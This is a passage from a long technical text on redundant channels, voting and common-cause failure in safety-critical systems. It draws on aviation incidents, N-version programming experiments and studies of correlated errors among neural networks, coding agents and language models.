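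A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. Suppose C is faulty and sends "high" to A and D, but "low" to B. Once A, B and D have exchanged what they received, each has two "highs" and one "low", and all three act on "high". If instead C is healthy and B is faulty, A and D still have two "highs" each and can disregard B's report. Without this exchange, healthy computers in a group of four can still act on different values.

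Tolerating f Byzantine units generally takes at least 3f + 1 units in total, which means four for one fault and seven for two. The proof reduces the general case to the three-machine example. If 3f computers could tolerate f faults, three machines could each simulate f of those computers. One faulty machine would affect only f of them, so three machines would tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Digital signatures relax the limit because A would detect any change B made to C's message.

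Not every three-channel system is designed to handle Byzantine faults. Feldstein (2004) built a flight control system with three channels to tolerate one fault, and tested it with Microsoft Flight Simulator. The thesis discusses Byzantine faults, but the design does not cover them.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (ATSB, 2011) traces the accident to false data from one of three redundant units, although the other two worked normally throughout.

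These units supplied the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers push the nose down to reduce it. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor labeled one quantity's value as another quantity. The unit marked the false angles as valid, and none of its built-in tests could detect this kind of error.

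The flight computers compared all three angles for consistency, then used the average of the first two. If either of those differed significantly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the false angle went into the calculation. Simple mid-value selection would have excluded it, because the other two angles were correct.

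According to ATSB, the reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations during development had all missed this weakness. The A330 and the related A340 had flown over 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the weakness had affected an aircraft's path. That is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ events per hour, though a rate based on one event is uncertain. ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous", for which regulators permit about 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the aircraft met its target despite the flaw. ATSB notes that Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it.

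### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report (reproduced in Adam Report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025*, 2026). Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next flight.

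A fast-moving particle can flip a bit in a computer. The software engineer Dewi Daniels explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that redundancy is the main defence, because the particle corrupts one channel and the others outvote it. Software can add another layer of defence. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and colleagues wrote a program that kept three copies of every critical value and repaired a damaged copy from the other two.

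EASA says a software update introduced the A320's susceptibility. The update, L104, ran on the elevator and aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll. The headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes it as protection against loss of control in flight. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked triple copies of its data, but calls this a guess.

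*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, adds that the dive probably happened while control was passing from one of these computers to the other. So the first computer may well have detected an error and disconnected itself as Airbus intended, but too late or too roughly to prevent the dive.

The Belgian space weather centre, in SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, points out that no solar proton storm was in progress that day, which makes a cosmic ray a more likely cause than a solar particle. It also says that Airbus inferred a particle strike by ruling out every other scenario on a test simulator. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than finding the flipped bit. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing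 factor".

Airlines went back to the previous software, L103+, a fix that did not depend on settling the matter. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, about 60% of those in service, and that about 1,000 older ones among them needed a hardware change. EASA's July directive also lets airlines install later computers that do not have the problem. The owner of a learned controller could reverse a bad update in the same way, provided someone had kept the old version and the plant had not changed in the meantime.

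### When correct controllers disagree

All these voters depend on healthy channels producing nearly the same output. Flight computers meet this condition because they apply the same control laws to nearly the same data. Identical copies of a learned controller also meet it, and voting among them protects against a broken processor or a flipped bit, but not against a mistake in training.

Designers could train three controllers separately in the hope that they would make different mistakes, although learned components often fail on the same inputs. Separately trained controllers may also give different outputs when none of them is wrong. For example, a car may be able to pass safely on either side of an obstacle in the middle of a wide, empty road. If one controller steers left and another steers right by the same amount, averaging their commands would send the car straight into the obstacle.

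Taking the middle value does not solve this. Add a third controller that stays in line and brakes hard, which is also safe:

| | Steering | Braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller 1 | Left | None |
| Controller 2 | Right | None |
| Controller 3 | Straight | Full |
| Middle value | Straight | None |

The voter takes its steering from controller 3 and its braking from the other two. As a result, the car drives into the obstacle at full speed, even though each controller chose a manoeuvre that would have avoided it.

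The tank can have the same trouble. Suppose its valve vibrates badly when it is between 25% and 75% open, but must average 40% open to meet demand. A controller can meet demand by opening the valve to 80% for one minute in every three and to 20% for the other two. If three controllers each command the wide opening in a different minute, the average command is always 40%, which makes the valve vibrate, and the middle value is always 20%, which supplies half the water the tank needs. A voter with a five-point threshold and a ten-second limit would also reject each controller in turn as faulty.

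The tank would probably recover, because the controllers would detect the falling level and hold the valve open longer until two of them overlapped, but the car would not have enough time to recover this way.

One remedy is to vote on the sensor readings and give the agreed values to identical copies of one controller, whose outputs should then match. This is conventional redundancy, and it cannot catch a training mistake that all the copies share. Another remedy is to vote on the type of manoeuvre and then combine only the commands of that type. In the car example, the three controllers would split between left, right and braking, so the designers would also need a default, such as braking in a straight line. The car must then keep to the chosen manoeuvre, because switching from left to right halfway through could be as bad as averaging the commands.

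Designers can also follow Airbus in putting one controller in charge at a time, so that the system never mixes two plans. The monitor must then check whether a command is safe instead of whether it resembles another controller's. This requires a definition of safety that covers every good manoeuvre, because otherwise the monitor would reject good plans for being unusual.

Airbus's experts have not settled how to use voting with AI. In the May talk *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) outlined possible uses for AI in the cockpit, including a "virtual co-pilot" that would notice when a pilot was incapacitated and continue the flight to a safe landing. The slide lists voting among the safeguards, but with a question mark ("Vote?").

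Protection systems have less of this problem because whether the tank's level is above 90% has one right answer, so even separately trained detectors should agree on it. Disagreement between learned controllers can also serve as a warning, even where a vote would be a poor way to choose the command. The two invented tank controllers that passed all the same tests gave commands 48 points apart at a level of 90%, so simply comparing the commands would have raised an alarm before the tank was full.

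## Why separately built versions fail together

Comparing two controllers raises an alarm only when their outputs differ, and identical copies of a program give the same output for the same input. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up for this reason on 4 June 1996, less than a minute after lift-off.

Ariane 5 carried two units that measured its motion, one active and one on standby, with the same hardware and software. The software came from Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, one routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the value exceeded the limit. The standby unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later. The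 main computer treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Shutting down is a reasonable response to a worn-out part, since the second unit will normally be healthy. It did not help here because both units contained the same mistake. Engineers call the failure of several channels from one shared cause a common cause failure. This failure was also a case of drift in the surroundings, because the rocket had changed while the software had stayed the same.

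Different software in the standby unit might have saved Ariane 5. A second team could have chosen a larger number format, or stopped the routine at lift-off, when it was no longer needed. But the requirements for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so a second team might just as easily have assumed Ariane 4's speeds.

### The argument for different versions

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, separate teams write N programs to the same specification. The teams may choose their own methods and avoid talking to each other, or a manager may require them to use different methods. All N programs run on every input, and a voter takes the majority result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the intuition behind this approach to the old belief that two heads are better than one.

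If the versions failed independently, voting would improve reliability as much as it does for independent hardware channels. Supporters also hoped to save on testing, since they expected voting to make up for faults that testers missed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports that someone even suggested ordering programs by mail from hobbyists.

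Manufacturers disagree about whether software diversity is worthwhile. Airbus chose different software for its two types of flight computer, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistaken requirements.

Programs written by teams working independently may not fail independently, because the teams are still solving the same problem.

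### The beta factor

Safety engineers often allow for shared failures with a single number, β. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. A channel's failure probability p then has a shared part, βp, and an individual part, (1 − β)p. A two-out-of-three system fails if the shared cause strikes or if at least two channels fail individually:

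P ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

If p = 10⁻⁴ and 5% of failures are shared, the first term, for shared failures, is 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is more than 150 times the second term, for independent failures, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Adding channels reduces only the second term, so the system's failure probability can never fall below one-twentieth of a single channel's.

A β of 0.05 may be optimistic, since Littlewood cites hardware data from Bourne, Edwards and colleagues (1981) that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. In their example, a two-out-of-three system may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Each channel could fail on 18 demands in 1,000 if the channels were independent, but on only five with a realistic allowance for shared failures.

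The tank's high-level trip loses some of its advantage in the same way. Each of its three level switches fails on 0.0008 of demands. If they fail independently, the voting set fails on about 0.000002 of demands, but if 10% of switch failures are shared, it fails on about 0.00008. With the valve's 0.0002 added, the tank overflows about once in 11,800 years with shared failures, compared with once in 16,500 years with independent ones.

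A fixed β also implies that improving the channels reduces shared and individual failures in the same proportion. Littlewood doubts this, because shared faults may be of a different kind. Suppose that individual faults contribute 9 × 10⁻⁵ to a channel's failure probability and shared faults 10⁻⁵, so that β is 0.1. If testing removes nine-tenths of the individual part and none of the shared part, each channel's failure probability falls to about a fifth of what it was, but β rises to 0.53 and the voting system hardly improves.

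In an experiment that Bishop describes, programmers wrote three versions of a reactor trip program from the same specification. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but it accounted for 10 of the 18 that were left after acceptance testing.

### What nuclear plants have recorded

A single nuclear plant has few common cause failures, so nine countries pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the database. The member countries operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. The database includes an event if one shared cause made two or more similar components fail or deteriorate. The event is a complete failure if every component in the group failed. A group-year is one year of observing a set of similar components that do the same job in one system.

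| Component | Events | Complete failures | Group-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 |
| Level measurement | 178 | 10 | 11,620 |
| Digital instrumentation and control | 10 | 5 | 59 |
| All types, including others | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 |

Level measurement failed completely about once in 1,160 group-years. This rate is far higher than the one obtained by multiplying the failure probabilities of three or four separate sensors.

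Five of the ten digital events were complete failures, compared with about one in 13 events for all components. This would fit a fault in shared software disabling every copy, but ten events are too few to give a reliable rate. Chatri and colleagues plan to use the digital events only for qualitative lessons.

The most common cause of complete failures was human action in design or operation, ahead of manufacturing defects. Staff usually apply one procedure to every component in a group, so a mistake in the procedure affects them all. A technician who calibrates the tank's three level sensors against the same bent dipstick would miscalibrate all three, even if they came from different makers. Chatri and colleagues therefore see value in having different people test and maintain the redundant components.

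### Some inputs are harder than others

Programs can fail together even if no single mistake affects them all. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why with a short probability argument.

Imagine all the programs that different teams might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. This fraction measures how difficult the input is. If someone picks a program and an input at random, the chance of failure is the average difficulty:

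p = E[θ]

Now pick two programs independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives the probability of a joint failure:

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The right-hand side follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Variance is never negative, so on average joint failures are at least as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

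The tank's controller had trouble with sudden falls in demand. Suppose that these falls make up 1% of inputs, that a tenth of all possible controllers would mishandle any given fall, and that every controller handles all other inputs correctly. Then

p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

Each controller fails with probability p = 0.001. If failures were independent, two controllers would fail together with probability p² = 0.000001, but they do so 100 times as often. The controllers fail only when demand has just fallen suddenly, so if one fails, the other's chance of failing is one in ten instead of one in a thousand. A majority vote among three such controllers fails with probability 0.00028, so a single controller fails less than four times as often as the vote.

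More versions still help when some inputs are harder than others, but slowly. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail and the average failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Five versions would bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but with the assumed spread of difficulty, it takes 17. If an input causes more than half of all programs to fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

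These are averages over all the programs that teams might write. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, but a buyer who orders two versions cannot count on getting such a pair.

### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same pool of possible programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Let one team use method A, with difficulty θA(x), and another use method B, with difficulty θB(x). The probability that both programs fail is then

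E[θA·θB] = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose the tank's trip has a float switch and a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank. Sludge can stop the float from rising. Warm liquid is less dense, which makes the pressure sensor read low. Let each condition be present on 1% of demands and defeat its device one time in ten, so that each device fails on one demand in a thousand. The chance that both fail depends on how the two conditions are related:

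| Sludge and warm liquid occur | Probability that both devices fail |
| --- | --- |
| Always together | 10⁻⁴ |
| Independently | 10⁻⁶ |
| Never together | 0 |

If warmth also produces the sludge, two different devices protect the plant no better than two float switches would. The engineers must therefore choose different devices and also know what makes each one fail.

Littlewood argues that, other things being equal, building two versions with different methods works better than building both with the same method. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, two A programs may well work better than one of each.

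In another experiment on reactor protection software, Bishop found that some pairs of faults were negatively correlated. One program's wrong outputs were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so at least one of them was always right. Other pairs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Varying the input to a single program is a cheaper form of diversity than building several versions. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment by Paul Ammann and John Knight that reran a program on slightly altered data after it failed. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

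It is very hard to show in advance that a particular pair of programs will fail independently. Confirming by observation that they fail together less than once in a billion hours would take billions of hours of tests, about as many as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

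### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson ran an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary missile defence system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers gave each program a different set of 200 random tests to pass, so that the tests would not filter out faults that several programs shared.

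The programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent.

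Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so one lecturer's teaching cannot explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other participants.

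Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for three versions voting together, about 17 times lower than for a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of proper N-version programming. They criticised the problem's small scale, the 200 acceptance tests and the lack of a strict communication protocol. Their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, used six versions of a flight control program. They found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

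Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults cannot test independence, which concerns whether versions fail on the same input. Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are in unrelated parts of the code. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six versions were practically one design. They cited a NASA experiment in which developers wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and the results also contradicted independence.

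Their answer is convincing on the statistics but, as they had acknowledged, leaves open how far the result extends to other programs. Bishop urges caution because the missile program combines many conditions with a logical OR, so a mistake in one condition shows only when all the others are false. All versions receive the same inputs, so this happens to all of them at once, and even unrelated faults then cause failures together. Bishop suspects that the missile program is something of a worst case in this respect.

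NASA's 20 programs, which process data from motion sensors, left little room for such hiding but still failed together. Bishop estimates that voting improved their reliability by an average factor of four, while the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30.

A later experiment produced results more favorable to N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk report on 34 student teams in Hong Kong who in 2002 wrote the same program as NASA's teams, from a corrected specification. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, only four versions failed on any of 100,000 random inputs. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, slightly fewer than the 63 or so expected from the individual failure counts if failures were independent. However, one pair failed together three times as often as expected. The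 overall result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because only four versions were faulty.

Before the acceptance tests, the 34 Hong Kong teams had made many of the same mistakes. Thirteen made the same one in the display module. Four failed to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits, as had 11 of NASA's teams 17 years earlier, working in another programming language. The acceptance tests, which were the same for every Hong Kong team, presumably removed many of these shared faults. Such testing is a sensible way to build a reliable system, but it works only if the people who write the tests do not share the programmers' misunderstanding.

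### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents, which write and test programs from written instructions, have made extra versions cheap to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the missile experiment with the original specification. The study used five agent tools with a total of 23 language models, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

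The agents' programs were good, and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Most of that expected number comes from one especially bad version, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so would often have failed alongside another version by chance. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number is still 429.

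Nearly all of the shared failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13.

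This mistake made 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. The 18 versions included programs in all three languages and from several agent tools. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition seems difficult rather than ambiguous, so clearer wording might not have helped. The models' overlapping training data may also have contributed, but the experiment could not separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty.

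Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a voting triple. Most of this improvement comes from outvoting the one bad version, which accounted for 56% of all failures. Leaving that version out would have reduced the single-version average to 173.

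Voting did little about the shared mistake. The 419 inputs account for an average of 157 failures per single version and 131 per triple. This is close to what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. The difficulty of these inputs is 18/48, or 0.375, and a majority of three randomly chosen versions fails on them with probability

3 × 0.375² − 2 × 0.375³ ≈ 0.32,

which is not much better than 0.375. The worst triples fail on all 419 inputs.

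Voting did protect against a very bad version, a benefit that Littlewood and colleagues also see in diversity. The worst single version had 10,469 failures, while the worst triple had 419. Choosing the right supplier would have done better still, because all 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex tool were free of failures. But the acceptance tests did not distinguish these versions from the others, since all 48 had passed.

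The comparison is more useful if the system can stop when its versions disagree. In 85% of the triples that fail on the shared inputs, one version has the right answer and the other two outvote it. Stopping at any disagreement would catch all of these cases. Only triples in which all three versions make the mistake, about 5% of all triples, would give no warning. The tank's trip could work this way, but an aircraft's flight computers could not, because they have to keep flying the aircraft.

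## Whether learned components make the same mistakes

Anyone who can train one tank controller can train two more overnight, each starting from different random numbers. N-version machine learning uses several such versions together. It takes even less work than getting extra programs from coding agents, but a vote among the versions still removes only the mistakes that most of them don't make.

### Three networks and a vote

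In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three neural networks of different designs on the same photographs of German traffic signs, then tested them on about 6,300 others. They counted a mistake as serious if it could lead to a bad accident, as when a network reads a speed limit of 20 as 70.

| System | Wrong answers | Serious mistakes |
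| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 5.83% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 2.63% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 1.87% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 2.12% | 17 |
| Weighted vote on probabilities | 1.60% | 11 |

The majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best network alone. If the three networks had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the photographs, a seventh of the vote's actual error rate. On a second set of signs, the vote and the best single network had nearly equal error rates, 0.43% and 0.44%.

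The weighted vote did better. It adds up the probabilities the networks assign to each sign, so one network's very high probability can outweigh lower probabilities from two others. It also gives more weight to networks whose earlier mistakes were less serious. The weights alone would not have helped, because EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the total weight and would have decided every vote. The fall from 17 serious mistakes to 11 is encouraging, though with such small counts it could partly be luck.

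Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared mistakes without choosing a voting rule. They ran seven object detectors, which find and label objects in an image, on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each group of detectors, they computed the share of objects that every detector got wrong, which no vote can recover, and the share that every detector got right.

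| Group | All wrong | Some right, some wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One YOLO detector with three cameras | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Three YOLO detectors with one camera | 13.1% | 13.6% |
| Three detectors of different designs with one camera | 5.4% | 30.5% |

A single detector from YOLO, a family of similar detectors, had an error rate of 19.4% with one camera. Adding two cameras reduced errors about as much as adding two other YOLO detectors, while using detectors with different designs reduced them much more. However, the cameras were only 30 centimetres apart, so they saw nearly the same scene.

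Majority voting lost much of the benefit of this diversity. None of the 35 possible trios beat the best single detector, which scored 0.588 on a standard accuracy measure, against 0.571 for the best trio. A group of four scored higher, at 0.609, under a rule that accepted any object two of them had found. Disagreement could also serve as a warning, but the most diverse trio disagreed on almost a third of the objects, which is too often for a car to stop each time.

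### Language models with the same wrong answer

Researchers have measured shared mistakes far more thoroughly in language models than in controllers, though nobody uses a language model for a control task like holding the level of a tank. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

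*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, with models that failed on a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote probably explain part of the shortfall. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote had no way to identify which model was right.

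Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same way.

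*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures whether models fail on the same question separately from whether they give the same wrong answer. Two models that give different wrong answers disagree, so comparing their answers can reveal the problem. The tank's trip has only two outputs, so two trip channels that both fail always agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the failure.

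Tests on pairs of models can miss the danger in a larger group. Suppose that controllers A, B and C face four equally common situations. The table lists the controllers that fail in each situation, for two imaginary sets of controllers:

| Situation | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets of three controllers, each controller fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as they would if the failures were independent. But all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first set and never in the second.

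In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that real models all failed together more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, no voting rule could have scored above 94.8% on this test, even with more models of the same kind.

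On an easier mix of questions, Chen found that the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one of them was right 96.7% of the time. Four programs that tried to pick the right model for each question closed less than a tenth of that gap. Diversity is still worth having, since Chen also found that a group of different models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

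### What correlation costs

If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the probability if failures are independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judged the same claims. The study tested 15 models from five families and read each verdict from the model's internal signals.

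Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time rather than 9.8%. With another way of reading the signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% at the original correlation reduces joint failures slightly more.

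Safety systems are different because their failures are rare. Let two tank controllers each fail on one input in a thousand, with a correlation of 0.1:

0.001² + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0001

Even a weak correlation between controllers can make joint failures 100 times as likely as they would be if the controllers failed independently. When failures are rare, the correlation ρ nearly equals the beta factor. At the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured across families, a second controller would fail more than a quarter of the time when the first one did. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay that high for much rarer mistakes.

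Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They gave the models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. It misses a model that is wrong about both claims, because that model's answers are still consistent.

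### Where shared mistakes come from

Some inputs are hard for every copy of a network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 60,000 training runs of one image classifier, differing only in their random numbers. About 36% of the resulting networks recognised one particular image, and 61% recognised another. The corresponding failure rates, about 64% and 39%, directly measure what Eckhardt and Lee called the difficulty of an input. Two newly trained copies would both fail on the first image with probability 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, so retraining with new random numbers is a poor source of diversity.

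An image that is hard for one design may be easy for another, but a sign covered in snow is hard for any network whose only input is the photograph. More training won't help much. The remedy is either better input, such as a map that lists the sign, or a system that can decline to answer.

The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers, mostly limiting the comparison to those with similar accuracy. Changing only the random seed altered a network's mistakes least. Changing the training settings, design, objective or dataset altered them more, in that order. Two networks with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% reached 83.4% when combined, which removed almost 30% of the better one's mistakes. They differed in both dataset and objective, so the result doesn't show how much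 each contributed.

Networks probably make some of the same mistakes because they learn the same features from the same images. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), networks of different designs shared more mistakes when they had more learned features in common. Very different methods can also rely on the same features. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positive correlations between the errors of every pair of models trained on the same data, and a simple linear model made errors similar to those of two neural networks. Training on data from another plant, or from a simulator that another team built, should reduce shared mistakes more than changing the network design.

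The best evidence on architecture is a statistical analysis of 349 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, even if they had different companies and base designs. Random choices would have matched 13% of the time. A shared company added about 7 percentage points, and a shared base design added about 8. Choosing models that differ in both is sensible, but most of the similarity remains.

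There is less evidence about the training objective, because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had only two networks trained on the same data with a different objective. Even without an experiment, though, it is clear that if the reward omits overflow, as in the experiment by Takami and colleagues, every controller that learns from it lacks an incentive to avoid overflow, whatever its design. A second team should therefore write its own reward from the plant's requirements.

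Even completely different models can fail together if they share a sensor. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) analyse groups of AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems. Their measure is the smallest number of faults that could reach enough voters to approve a bad change. If three of five votes are enough, and three voters read the same outdated data, that number is one. They prove that adding voters cannot raise it unless the number of votes required also rises. At the tank, the number is one for three different controllers that share a level sensor. Under majority voting, it rises to two if each controller has its own sensor and nothing else connects them.

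### What the evidence says about controllers

Nearly all of these measurements come from perception or language tasks. Unlike an image classifier, a controller changes its next input with each command, so it can often correct a small mistake a moment later, but it can also make the mistake worse. There seems to be no published measurement of how often separately trained process controllers fail on the same ordinary inputs.

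Most of the experiments on controllers use adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a failure. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that images altered to fool one network often fool another, even one trained on different images. This effect, called transfer, shows that separately trained networks can share weaknesses that ordinary tests would not find.

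*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found the same effect in networks that play video games. Attacks transferred less well between networks trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered scores in most games. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested robot controllers that learned by imitation, using different algorithms but the same type of image-processing network. Again, attacks generally did the most damage to controllers that used the algorithm the attacks were designed against.

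Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, studied a problem closer to the tank's. They altered the physical state of simulated robots, for example by shifting a joint very slightly, and searched for states from which a controller would let the robot fall. They then tested other controllers for the same robot from those states. For a one-legged hopping robot, between 13% and 98% of the states that caused one controller to fail also caused another to fail.

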